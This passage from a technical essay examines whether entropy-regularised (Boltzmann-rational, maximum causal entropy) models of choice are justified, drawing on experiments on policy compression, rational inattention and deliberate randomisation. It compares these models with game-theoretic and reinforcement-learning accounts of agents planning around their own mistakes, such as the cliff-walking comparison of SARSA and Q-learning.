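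Policy compression, a theory from psychology, uses the same formula but treats it as a measure of how demanding it is to remember and use a different response for each state. Lai and Gershman (2024) call this quantity policy complexity in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. A perfect policy has a complexity of 1.58 bits if three equally common pictures each require a different key, and zero if one key is right for all three.

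Under policy compression, a fixed habit therefore incurs no penalty, and neither does tossing a coin in every state. With a uniform reference policy, a commuter who takes the direct train every day incurs a penalty for precision each morning, although they hardly need to think about the choice. If the reference policy instead reflects what they usually do, the penalty disappears, and the model no longer predicts that they will keep going back to the fragile route.

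### Less time, more habit

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the tilted softmax on puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and the player set the colours of three central circles so that each patch matched at least one of them in colour and position. Only one of the eight possible settings was a solution. Thirty people practised for 90 rounds of 10 seconds and then played 285 rounds lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long they had.

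The model used one value of β for each time limit, a set of utilities for each puzzle, and a reference policy based on how often the player chose each of the eight settings overall. Its predictions differed from the actual choice frequencies by an average of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a softmax without a reference policy. When time was short, players relied on their habitual answers, and β rose roughly logarithmically with the time allowed. Ortega and Stocker list maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning among the models these results contradict, because it has no reference policy.

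That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Ortega and Stocker estimated the reference policy from the same choices they used the model to explain, so we should expect a better fit. They also estimated the utilities from the choices rather than the payoffs, so this is mainly a test of whether a single number can capture the effect of time.

Lai and Gershman tested sharper predictions by recruiting 200 people online to learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, a picture appeared three times as often as either of the others, which made its key the most common correct response. When people got one of the other pictures wrong, they favoured that key over the other wrong one. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two pictures. In another task, two of the pictures each had two keys that were always rewarded, one of which was also correct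 for the third picture. People preferred the shared key, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. A plain softmax predicts no preference in either task, because the competing keys have the same value.

Lai and Gershman then cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations and choices became more random. People also pressed the most common key more often where it was second best, but they made no more of the corresponding mistakes on the other two pictures. So their errors moved towards habit. If a shortage of time only raised the temperature of a plain softmax, the errors would have spread evenly.

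These are good reasons to include a reference policy. They are weaker evidence on whether people choose more precisely when more is at stake, because both experiments varied time, and Lai and Gershman matched the average and maximum rewards between conditions.

### Higher stakes and the Shannon cost

Economists have tested how stakes affect accuracy, and the logarithm in the rational inattention model with Shannon costs gives a precise prediction. Suppose people choose between two equally likely answers, with a payment of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If they are right 75% of the time, their odds of success are 3 to 1. Under the model, doubling the payment squares the odds, so they should be right 90% of the time. Tripling it cubes the odds, which should raise accuracy to 96%.

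In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) tested how mistakes respond to incentives and found that people respond less than the Shannon model implies. They proposed a more general family of entropy costs that fits the data better.

Dean and Neligh (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Their laboratory subjects adjusted their attention to incentives, as the general theory predicts. In a 2017 draft, they also say that this rules out random utility models in which attention is fixed. But the data were inconsistent with costs linear in Shannon entropy. The best fit came from a generalisation that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

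The Shannon cost might fail on that last point because mutual information depends only on probabilities. If the possibilities are equally likely, the Shannon cost of learning whether a train leaves from platform 3 or platform 8 is the same as that of learning whether it is running at all. But a traveller glancing at a distant board would find it harder to tell 3 from 8 than to see whether the train is running.

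The experiments support the idea that precision takes effort and that people put in more effort when precision is worth more, but they count against the specific cost function that produces the entropy term. Many cost functions would make a bounded agent careful when stakes are high and careless when they are low, so the intuition about effort cannot by itself justify using Shannon entropy. However, the experiments used attention tasks, and avoiding slips when a person already knows what to do could have a different cost function.

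### Whether randomness is free

All of these accounts let the agent save effort by being random. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026) question this in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*. They compare a policy that always takes the same action with one that spreads its choices over four actions in the same proportions in every state. Both have zero policy complexity, but Garrido-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the second is at least slightly harder to use, because the agent has to remember four actions and their probabilities instead of one action.

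Their evidence is indirect. People take longer to respond when the probabilities of their actions in a given state are more even, and longer responses often indicate more mental work. Lai and Gershman's own model of response times already includes a separate term for this kind of uncertainty, although it is not part of their definition of cost. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues propose to include it:

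cost = I(S;A) + η H(A|S)

H(A|S) is the average entropy of the agent's actions once it knows the state, and η is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The best policy becomes

π(a|s) ∝ exp( [ Q(s,a)/α + log P(a) ] / (1 − η) )

Any η above zero makes the policy sharper. If two actions are equally common overall, raising η from 0 to 0.5 can increase how often the agent chooses correctly from 88% to 98%. Randomness within a state still lowers the total cost, but by less than when η is zero.

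Garrido-Pérez and colleagues propose this model but do not fit it to any data. Fitting it would be difficult because the extra term removes concavity, which guarantees that the standard algorithm finds the best policy. Also, if all actions are equally common overall, η has the same effect on choices as lowering the temperature from α to α(1 − η). Choices alone can distinguish the two only when some actions are more habitual than others, because η strengthens the pull of habit as well as the response to reward.

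Another possible explanation for the response times is that people hesitate between two similar options because they are still trying to choose precisely. The delay would then be a cost of trying to avoid randomness, which is the kind of cost the original theory describes.

### Fragile plans as demanding plans

In the original argument about trains, people avoid mistake-sensitive strategies because they make mistakes. In the new version, they avoid them because of the cost of the precision these strategies require. That cost explains both the traveller's mistakes and the traveller's caution, so the argument does not need a separate tendency to foresee slips.

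The two junctions from the previous section, worth 6.2 and 9.5 to a traveller with α = 10, illustrate this. At the first, where a wrong move lowers the payoff by 10, the traveller loses an average of 2.7 through mistakes and 1.1 through the effort of avoiding others. At the second, where a wrong move lowers the payoff by only 1, the traveller takes the better move just 52% of the time, losing about 0.5 through mistakes and almost nothing through effort.

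Archer and colleagues, who simulate agents with information costs, write that these costs can lead an agent to give up a short, complicated route for a longer one that is simpler and safer. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) gives the example of a driver on a crowded road. Overtaking and tailgating save time but demand close attention and quick reactions, so a policy trained to use little information would stay in line and leave a larger gap. Bhui and colleagues suggest that people do the same when they take a longer but simpler route through a city to avoid getting lost. These examples illustrate what the theory implies but do not measure how often real travellers behave this way.

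Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, come closer to testing it on people. Participants saw one of six pictures and pressed one of seven keys. Each picture had its own best key, and the seventh was a "safety" key that gave a small reward for any picture. The time limit was 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds, and participants lost a point for responding late. As the theory predicts, people used the safety key more when they had less time (the regression coefficient on the time limit was −0.31, with a standard error of 0.03). However, thirteen participants did much worse than they would have by always pressing the safety key.

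Like the direct train, the safety key gives a modest result that does not depend on getting anything else right. But a person who expects to guess wrong with only half a second to respond would also choose it, even if precision had no cost. The experiment also consists of single choices, so nobody had to decide whether to start a plan that a later mistake could ruin.

The accounts of the cost of precision differ on plans of that kind. On a short cut along a narrow ledge, for example, a walker has only to keep going straight, but one sideways step would be fatal. With control costs, the precision needed carries a penalty at every step, so a longer path across a field may be better. With policy compression, always going straight carries no penalty, because the right action never changes, so the ledge is penalised no more than the field. The same is true of a tight connection that a commuter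 has made every day for ten years. A defender who argues from the cost of precision to the avoidance of mistake-sensitive plans in general must therefore count the effort of carrying out an action, even when the person knows exactly what to do.

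## Two readings that do not involve mistakes: the observer's ignorance and the value of choice

If the entropy term measures the effort that precision takes, it describes the traveller. Ziebart started from the view that it describes only what an observer doesn't know. On this view, the traveller's behaviour may be completely regular, and the probabilities express the uncertainty of whoever is trying to predict the next move.

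### The least committed guess

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle, the general form of the rule that Ziebart and colleagues applied to the taxi drivers. The principle is to adopt the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other would be more definite than the facts justify.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this principle to justify the softmax. They study how a robot can learn what people want by treating many kinds of behaviour, including switching the robot off, as roughly rational choices. In an appendix, they suppose the observer knows only that a person's average reward is ε below the best available. The derivation of the highest-entropy distribution follows the same steps as for the tilted softmax, but adds a multiplier β for this requirement.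 The result is again a softmax, with the probability p(a) proportional to exp(βR(a)), where β takes the value that makes the average shortfall equal ε. As ε approaches zero, β grows without limit. If ε equals what the person would lose by choosing at random, β is zero, and if ε is larger than that, β is negative.

Take three trains worth 10, 8 and 0, and suppose we know that a traveller averages 9. They might take the first and second trains equally often. They might also take the first on nine days out of ten and the third on the tenth. The maximum entropy forecast is 63% for the first train, 34% for the second and 3% for the third, with β at about 0.3. (With only two trains, the average would fix the probabilities by itself and Jaynes's principle would have nothing to add.)

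Satisficing, Simon's term for settling on an acceptable option, seems to differ from Boltzmann rationality, though Jeon and colleagues conclude that the two are "in fact equivalent". Simon's house seller accepts an offer if it reaches $15,000, and he wouldn't occasionally take $5,000 even if his average stayed high. Similarly, a traveller who accepts any train worth at least 8 will board whichever of the first two arrives and never the third. If each of those two comes first half the time, this traveller also averages 9, so ε is the same. But the softmax gives some probability to the third train, and it makes the first train more likely than the second, though the traveller doesn't care which of the two they get.

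If we applied Jaynes's principle to the threshold itself, we would give equal probabilities to all the acceptable options and zero to the rest. The softmax appears only because Jeon and colleagues replace the threshold with an average. They say that the derivation adds no other assumptions about the person's choice, but replacing the threshold is itself a substantial assumption. They have shown that the softmax is a sensible forecast of a person's choices when we know only their average performance.

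### A robust forecast

The worst-case guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues proved applies to this kind of forecast. They measure the forecast's quality by log loss, which is −log q if the forecaster gave probability q to what the traveller then did. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and infinite if the forecaster had ruled the action out.

In the example with three trains, the softmax forecast has an average loss of 0.77 whether the traveller alternates between the first two trains or takes the first train nine days out of ten and the worst one on the tenth. The two losses are exactly equal because −log p(a) equals a constant minus βR(a), so the average loss depends only on the average reward, which the forecaster knows. A forecaster who had committed to one of these patterns would have an infinite loss if the traveller followed the other.

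Ziebart and colleagues describe a game in which nature picks the behaviour that is hardest to predict, consistent with the known averages, while the forecaster tries to minimise prediction loss. They prove that the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy is the forecaster's best strategy when actions come one at a time and the forecaster knows how the environment responds to them. Their 2008 method lacks this guarantee when chance affects the outcome.

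The approach needs no theory of why people fall short. To test it, Ziebart and colleagues simulated five imperfect helicopter flights by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering. A rival method, which relies on finding a cost function that makes the flights optimal, did badly because no such function existed. The cost function inferred with the MCE model produced a controller that always flew at least as well as the simulated flights, and often better.

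However, the guarantee protects only the forecaster. Someone who takes the worst train every tenth day gains nothing when an observer predicts them well. The principle also gives us no reason to expect caution. If a commuter often takes tight connections, and the average number of tight connections is one of the quantities the observer matches, the fitted model will predict them just as often.

### Reasons the observer cannot see

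Economists have a model of the observer's ignorance that is more specific about what the observer is missing. In a random utility model, each option has a value

U(a) = v(a) + e(a)

and the person always takes the option with the highest U. The observer knows v but not e, which might reflect the person's mood or something they heard that morning. As Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki put it, such behaviour looks random to the analyst "but is deterministic from the point of view of the agent".

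If the e terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the observer sees softmax choices. The spread of the distribution sets the temperature α. Daniel McFadden built much of the modern economics of choice on this model. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) recounts John Yellott's 1977 proof that, if the noise is independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options, only the Gumbel distribution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA requires that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available.

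The model also reproduces the soft value. Before a person knows e, the expected value of the option they will choose is α log Σ exp(v/α), provided the noise averages zero. At the walker's fork, with paths worth 2 and 0, this is again 2.13. The walker expects slightly more than 2 because the usually worse path is better on some days. The 12% of walks that take that path are therefore good decisions, made for reasons the observer doesn't know.

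In the earlier example of two junctions, a wrong move loses the traveller 10 at the first and only 1 at the second. With Gumbel noise and α = 10, the junctions are worth 13.1 and 16.4 respectively. The traveller prefers the second because they are more likely to find an option there that suits them on the day. They never make a mistake and never allow for one, yet they choose exactly as an MCE agent would. So even a perfect fit between the MCE model and people's journeys would not show that people avoid fragile plans because they expect to make mistakes.

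### Chance and choice

In the random utility model, options are valuable because the traveller will learn something before choosing. The computer scientist Silviu Pitis takes the value of choice as a premise and asks what follows.

Pitis starts from a conflict with expected utility theory, whose Independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the weighted average of its outcomes. The soft value exceeds this average by the entropy bonus, so an entropy-regularised agent seems to violate the axiom whenever it chooses. Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the axiom to chance but not to choice. If someone else spun a wheel that sent the walker down the good path 88% of the time, the prospect would be worth 1.76. If the walker chooses with the same probabilities, it is worth 2.13. Pitis calls the difference of 0.37 an option premium. He argues that the premium exists because an agent that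 chooses can still do something else, for example if it learns more.

He then imposes four axioms:

1. The agent follows expected utility theory when it compares fixed plans, where all the randomness comes from the environment.
2. If two plans begin with the same action, the agent ranks them in the same way before and after taking it.
3. The relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their values (Policy IIA). The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed (Value IIA).
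4. Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

He also assumes that the agent averages in the usual way over chance events that lead to further choices. His theorem covers agents with at least three actions and discount factors below 1. Such an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it follows the MCE policy (the softmax policy over soft values) for some positive β.

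The first step of the proof is short. By Policy IIA, the odds of a against b are some function ψ of the difference between their values. The odds of a against b, multiplied by the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against c. Therefore

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). For example, if an advantage of one minute triples the odds, an advantage of two minutes must multiply them by nine. The psychologist Duncan Luce used the same argument in 1959. The argument needs a third action, because with only two there are no separate odds to multiply together, and many other functions would also work.

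This step produces the softmax but no entropy bonus. An agent could choose by softmax and still value the fork at 1.76. Value IIA, together with the other axioms, rules this out because it leads to

π(a) = 1 − exp(−β × value lost by removing a)

Closing the good path would lower the value of the walker's choice by 2.13, and closing the bad one would lower it by 0.13, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption that is "doing much of the work". He also acknowledges that the axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable" and that they leave β undetermined.

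Pitis offers the axioms as rules for designing agents, and contrasts this with Luce's aim of modelling people, so the theorem is not evidence about how anyone travels. The last part of the fourth axiom is the hardest to reconcile with the argument about trains, because it implies that an extra option can never make the agent worse off. That is reasonable for an agent that always does what it intends, but a person who makes mistakes may take the extra option by accident. If a walker takes the bad path by mistake 12% of the time, a locked gate across it would raise their average from 1.76 to 2. The argument about trains is about people who make such mistakes, and Pitis's axioms exclude them.

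### When more options are worse

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, drop the assumption that people always welcome more options. They start from discounted logit, which is the economists' name for a random utility model with Gumbel noise at every step, and add a parameter κ for how much a person dislikes large menus. In the notation used here, a menu of n options is worth

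α log Σ exp(Q/α) − κ α log n

When κ = 0, this is the soft value, and the person would always like another option. When κ = 1, it is the value under a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Fudenberg and Strzalecki call this case "error-averse" because the person behaves as if worried about choosing bad options by accident. Values of κ between 0 and 1 combine a liking for randomness with a penalty on attention.

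They prove that a person with n options will want another one only if they would then choose it with a probability above

1 − (n/(n+1))^κ

For someone with one option, this threshold is zero if κ = 0, 29% if κ = 0.5 and 50% if κ = 1. The walker takes the bad path 12% of the time, so a walker with κ above about 0.18 would like the gate locked.

All these walkers take the good path at the fork 88% of the time, whatever κ is. As with the KL penalty and the plain bonus, they differ only earlier, when deciding whether to go to the fork at all, and only if routes differ in their number of options or steps. A fear of choosing badly by accident corresponds to κ = 1, and the MCE policy has κ = 0.

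The parameter κ also affects when people want to decide. With κ = 0, each decision brings a bonus, so an impatient person wants to decide as early as possible. With κ at 1 or more, each decision is a burden, so the person puts it off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki give the example of a magazine reader who can either subscribe or decide about each issue separately. Ignoring prices, a reader who would skip one issue in five is more likely than not to subscribe if κ is above 0.32, just to avoid the repeated decisions.

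Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer having one great option alone to having it alongside several awful ones, because they know that choosing takes effort and that they make mistakes. They knew of no evidence on how common this attitude is.

### Randomising on purpose

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015; published 2017) gives better evidence on whether people ever want their choices to be random. In its experiment, 80 students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries. One question offered either a 50% chance each of 10 and 90 tokens, or a 50% chance of 45 tokens and a 25% chance each of 32 and 56, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. The students answered each question several times but were paid for one randomly chosen round, so they could not spread their risk across several payoffs by varying their answers.

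In the first part of the experiment, other questions separated the repetitions, and 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. This could be due to mistakes, forgetting or changes of mind. In a later part, the students knew they would see each question three times in a row, and 71% still varied their answers. On the hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, they took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and about two seconds over each of the others, roughly the time needed to move the mouse.

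The students could also pay one token in some rounds to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. In a final questionnaire, 79% of those who had varied their answers in the consecutive repetitions said they had done it deliberately, and none said it was a mistake. The most common reasons concerned hedging, variety or how risky the lotteries were. Agranov and Ortoleva found similar behaviour when they raised the stakes tenfold, with 13 of 26 Caltech students varying their answers to a single question.

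These results do not quite rule out the other explanations. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that their test assumes a person's tastes stay the same between consecutive repetitions. A random utility model with new noise for every choice, like the one that reproduces the MCE policy, could also produce varied answers. The questionnaire is even weaker evidence, since people may invent reasons afterwards or be reluctant to admit mistakes. The paid coin tosses are harder to explain away, because someone who already knows which lottery they prefer would be paying for a chance of getting the other one.

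Other researchers have found the same thing in different settings. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews a study of German university applicants who had to submit several rankings of universities, although only one, chosen at random, would count. Fourteen per cent submitted contradictory rankings, though they had no strategic reason to. The review treats deliberate randomising as a cause of varied choices, alongside mistakes and changing preferences. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicates the original finding and reports that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explains it. People randomised more when the lotteries' most noticeable features pointed in different directions, which suggests that they were torn between the lotteries rather than short of mental capacity.

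The liking for randomness does not follow the pattern that the entropy bonus predicts. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's easy questions, one lottery paid 17 tokens for certain and the other paid 17 or 18. The average payoffs differed by half a token, yet only 6% of the students varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart. In a hard question, the average payoffs differed by 7.25 tokens and 48% varied their answers. A softmax over average payoffs predicts more variation in the first question than in the second. Even after Agranov and Ortoleva adjusted for each student's attitude to risk, differences in expected utility explained little of the variation.

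Deliberate randomising also has different consequences from slipping. People would pay to prevent their slips, whereas some of these students paid to have a coin decide. More importantly, a person who randomises on purpose can stop when it matters. A traveller who varies their route on an ordinary day can still follow the signs carefully when they have four minutes to change trains, so they have no unintended actions to plan around. They might avoid tight connections anyway, because these leave no room for variety. In that case the MCE policy would predict their route correctly, but Skalse and Abate's explanation for it would be wrong.

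## The rival view: planning around one's own mistakes without an entropy bonus

A traveller who knows they make real mistakes can plan for them as they would for late trains, without adding a reward for unpredictability. A missed connection has the same effect on the average journey time whether the train was late or the traveller got off at the wrong stop. With the times given earlier, the direct train is the better choice if they miss the connection every other day, but not if they miss it one day in five.

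This view accepts that people make mistakes and therefore tend to avoid plans that are sensitive to them, but it explains both without an entropy bonus. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) starts from much the same premise, that people make mistakes and may change their behaviour because they expect to make more.

### A fixed chance of slipping

The simplest version uses the trembling hand, as Selten defined it in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). Let ε be the chance of a slip at each decision point, and let σ(b|s) be the probability that a slip in state s results in action b. An agent that allows for its own slips then uses these values:

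Q_slip(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ V_slip(s′) ]

V_slip(s) = (1 − ε) max_b Q_slip(s,b) + ε Σ_b σ(b|s) Q_slip(s,b)

The term with σ is the only change from an ordinary optimal agent. At the two junctions from earlier, the right move is worth 10, while the wrong one is worth 0 at the first junction and 9 at the second. If the traveller makes the wrong move by mistake 10% of the time, the junctions are worth 9 and 9.9 on average, so the traveller prefers the second. Once there, the traveller always intends the right move, because sometimes intending the wrong one would lower the average.

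Selten used mistakes to rule out equilibria that depend on foolish behaviour at points the players never reach, not to describe how people err, and he let the chance of a mistake shrink towards zero. But he also treated each decision point as if a separate agent with the same player's payoffs made the choice there, so a player has to allow for their own later mistakes as well as other people's.

Game theorists disagree about whether a rational player should plan around their own mistakes. Suppose a player can do a job alone or hand it to a partner, and gets 1 if whoever does the job makes no mistake and 0 otherwise. On Selten's approach, the player may hand the job over if they expect to slip more often than the partner. In 1984 Eric van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other people's mistakes but not for their own later ones, so the player keeps the job.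 Jean-François Mertens argued in 1992 that van Damme's concept is better. That may be right for ideally rational players, but the argument about trains depends on Selten's version, because its traveller avoids the connections for fear of their own mistakes.

### Costly slips are rarer

Selten's slips can have any probabilities, as long as they are small. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced a stricter standard called proper equilibrium, which assumes that people are much less likely to make costly mistakes. If action a is worse than action b, then

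p(a) ≤ ε p(b)

where ε is again a small number. With ε = 0.01, a player takes the worse action at most a hundredth as often as the better one, whether the difference between them is a penny or a fortune. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) criticises this approach because it gives no reason why severe mistakes should be so much rarer than harmless ones.

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes the probability of a mistake fall smoothly as its cost rises. In its most common form, the rule is the softmax. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended it to games that people play in stages. For a single traveller, the staged version is

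π(a|s) = exp(Q_qr(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_qr(s,b)/α)

Q_qr(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ V_qr(s′) ]

V_qr(s) = Σ_b π(b|s) Q_qr(s,b)

We solve the problem by starting with the last choice, where the payoffs are known, and working out how often the traveller will choose correctly. This gives the average value of reaching that choice. We then use this value to evaluate the choice before it, and so on back to the first.

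The MCE policy uses the same softmax and backward procedure, but the value of a later state differs because V_qr leaves out the entropy bonus that V_soft adds to the average. At the walker's fork, V_qr is 1.76 and V_soft is 2.13.

The entropy bonus can make an agent more cautious than its mistakes alone would justify. With α = 10, a quantal response traveller values the two junctions at 7.3 and 9.5, a gap of 2.2, while the gap for an MCE traveller is 3.3. The extra 1.1 comes from the larger entropy bonus at the second junction, where the traveller chooses almost at random because the moves are worth nearly the same. Unlike a quantal response agent, an MCE agent also has a reason to seek out forks that make no difference to its reward.

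Allowing for mistakes doesn't always make people cautious. Goeree and colleagues analyse the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass. If the first player takes at once, they get 40 cents and the other gets 10. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps them, and after four passes the first player gets 640 and the second 160. Perfect players would take immediately. At the last stage, the second player would take 320 rather than pass and get 160. The first player should therefore take 160 just before that instead of being left with 80, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage.

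Goeree and colleagues make the probability of each choice proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power 1.16, which they fitted to laboratory play. This is a softmax applied to the logarithm of the payoff. The second player then passes by mistake 31% of the time at the last stage. That makes passing at the third stage worth about 253 to the first player, well above the 160 from taking, so the first player takes only 37% of the time there and 16% of the time at the start. The model makes players cautious only where mistakes do harm, and here they are bolder because the other player's mistakes may benefit them.

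### Walking along a cliff

The cliff-walking grid in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook is a standard example of harmful slips in reinforcement learning. The grid has four rows of twelve squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent learns by trial and error, and on 10% of its moves it explores by picking a direction at random.

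The shortest path takes 13 moves and runs right along the edge of the cliff. An algorithm called Q-learning learns to follow it, while another, SARSA, learns a longer and safer path through the upper part of the grid. Both keep an estimate of the value of each move in each square. After every move, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: R + γ max_b Q(s′,b)

SARSA: R + γ Q(s′,a′)

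Here a′ is the move the agent actually makes next, whether deliberately or at random. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. When the agent is on the edge, a′ is occasionally a step off the cliff, which lowers SARSA's estimate for the move before it. Q-learning uses the best next move instead, so its estimate for walking along the edge stays high however often the agent falls. Its estimates approach Q∗, the values a Boltzmann-rational agent uses.

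A random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping into the cliff from each square beside it. The edge path passes through eleven such squares, counting the start, so roughly a quarter of attempts end in a fall. Walking one row higher adds only two moves, and the agent then has to slip more than once to fall. The edge path is better only if the agent explores on fewer than roughly one move in 130.

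Q-learning therefore earns less than SARSA while both continue to explore, even though it has correctly learned the best path for an agent that never slips. Their estimates can also differ greatly. In a smaller grid from a UBC artificial intelligence course (*CPSC 422, Lecture 10*, 2021), the best first move has an estimated value of 19.1 under Q-learning and 6.8 under SARSA when the agent follows its own estimates 80% of the time.

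An agent with limited abilities can use SARSA to account for its own slips without averaging over every possible one, which would be more work than finding the best plan. The agent learns from how its attempts turn out, so it doesn't even need to know how often it slips. A commuter who has missed the same connection several times can learn to avoid it in the same way. This works less well for rare disasters, because the agent has to experience one, such as falling off the cliff, to learn to avoid it.

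### An entropy-regularised walker

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, tested an entropy-regularised learner on a cliff of this kind. Their algorithm, G-learning, is a version of Q-learning with a KL penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy. It starts with a very high temperature and lowers it as the agent gains experience. Fox and colleagues designed it to handle noisy early estimates, because an agent that always trusts the estimate that looks best tends to be too optimistic.

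In the test by Fox and colleagues, the penalty was 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, and the agent explored on 10% of its moves. Over the first 250,000 updates, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA, a variant of SARSA that averages over the possible next moves, but "for a different reason". An agent near the edge needs precision to rule out moving down, whereas one far from it can move more or less at random without much harm.

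That penalty depends on the temperature, α, and equals α log(4/3) for ruling out one of four equally likely moves. Fox and colleagues set α to a million divided by the number of updates, so it was still 4 after 250,000 updates. At that temperature, the penalty for ruling out the downward move would be 1.15 on every square beside the cliff, slightly more than the penalty for taking an extra step.

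The two approaches give the same values when α is very high. The agent then acts at random without penalty, so the value of a square is the average result of moving at random from there. V_slip gives the same value if every move is a slip and all directions are equally likely. As α falls, G-learning allows for less randomness, although the agent still explores on 10% of its moves. As α approaches zero, G-learning becomes Q-learning and goes back to the edge, while SARSA stays on the safer path as long as exploration continues. So G-learning's caution came from a temperature that Fox and colleagues had chosen to speed up learning, and it did not depend on how often the agent actually slipped.

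The test also supports the KL penalty more clearly than the plain entropy bonus of the MCE policy. With a plain bonus at α = 4, a random step would add a bonus of α log 4, or about 5.5, and incur a penalty of only 1. If the journey ended at the goal, the agent would therefore have an incentive to avoid reaching it.

### Worst-case slips

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, build slips directly into the decision problem. The agent chooses a policy π, but with probability ρ an adversary takes control and follows its own policy π̄, so the agent's actual behaviour is

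(1 − ρ) π(a|s) + ρ π̄(a|s)

The adversary tries to make the total reward as low as possible, and the agent chooses the policy that does best against it. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = (1 − ρ) max_b Q(s,b) + ρ min_b Q(s,b)

This is the formula for V_slip with every slip resulting in the worst available action.

Tessler and colleagues prove that such a problem always has a non-random optimal policy. The agent's choice matters only when the adversary is not in control, and then the agent can take the best action. In a second version, the adversary instead adds a disturbance to every action. The most damaging disturbance depends on what the agent is doing, so a predictable agent is easier to exploit, and the best policy may be random. This reason to randomise does not apply to a traveller's absent-minded mistakes, because they are not chosen to exploit the traveller's habits.

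Tessler and colleagues also answer a question about the robustness theorems by showing that we can treat slips as changes in the world. The first version of their problem is equivalent to one in which the agent acts perfectly but the adversary alters the environment and the rewards within certain limits. The first version requires neither an entropy bonus nor the pessimistic reward in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem. Simulated robots trained this way coped better with sudden pushes and changes in mass. They also did better when nothing disturbed them, which surprised Tessler and colleagues. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) keeps the first version's definition of a slip, in which the adversary takes over with probability at most ρ, and applies it to agents that learn over repeated attempts.

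The worst-case assumption is much too pessimistic as a model of people. Someone waiting on a platform could always step in front of a train, so a traveller who expected to do the worst possible thing 1% of the time would never take the train. A realistic model needs a σ based on the slips people actually make, such as misreading 3 as 8.

### More care when more is at stake

The main objection to assuming a fixed chance of slipping is that people are more careful when a mistake would do more harm. Most people stumble less often on a narrow ledge than on a lawn. If dangerous slips become rare enough, a person may not need to avoid plans that risk them.

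van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, build on van Damme's control costs, which allow for this, and also limit how careful people can be. The agent pays δv(ε) to keep its chance of slipping at ε, where δ is the weight on effort and v grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If a slip would lose the agent l, the best choice of ε satisfies

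−v′(ε) = l/δ

The left side is the extra effort needed to make slips slightly rarer, and the right side is the benefit. In one example, van Damme and Weibull use v(ε) = ε − log ε, which gives

ε = δ / (δ + l)

With δ = 1, the agent slips 50% of the time if a slip loses 1, 9% if it loses 10, and 1% if it loses 100. The agent always intends the best action, as in Selten's model, so all the randomness comes from slips it does not find worth preventing.

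The agent still has a reason to avoid risky steps. In this example, the expected harm from slips plus the effort of preventing others, measured relative to taking no care, is δ log(1 + l/δ). This total grows slowly as l rises, but without limit. The table compares it with the totals under two other models of slips, for a step with one right action and one wrong one. Each figure shows how much the risk of a slip lowers the value of the step.

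| Loss from a slip | Fixed 10% chance of a slip | Softmax slips, α = 3 | Chosen level of care, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 4.62 |

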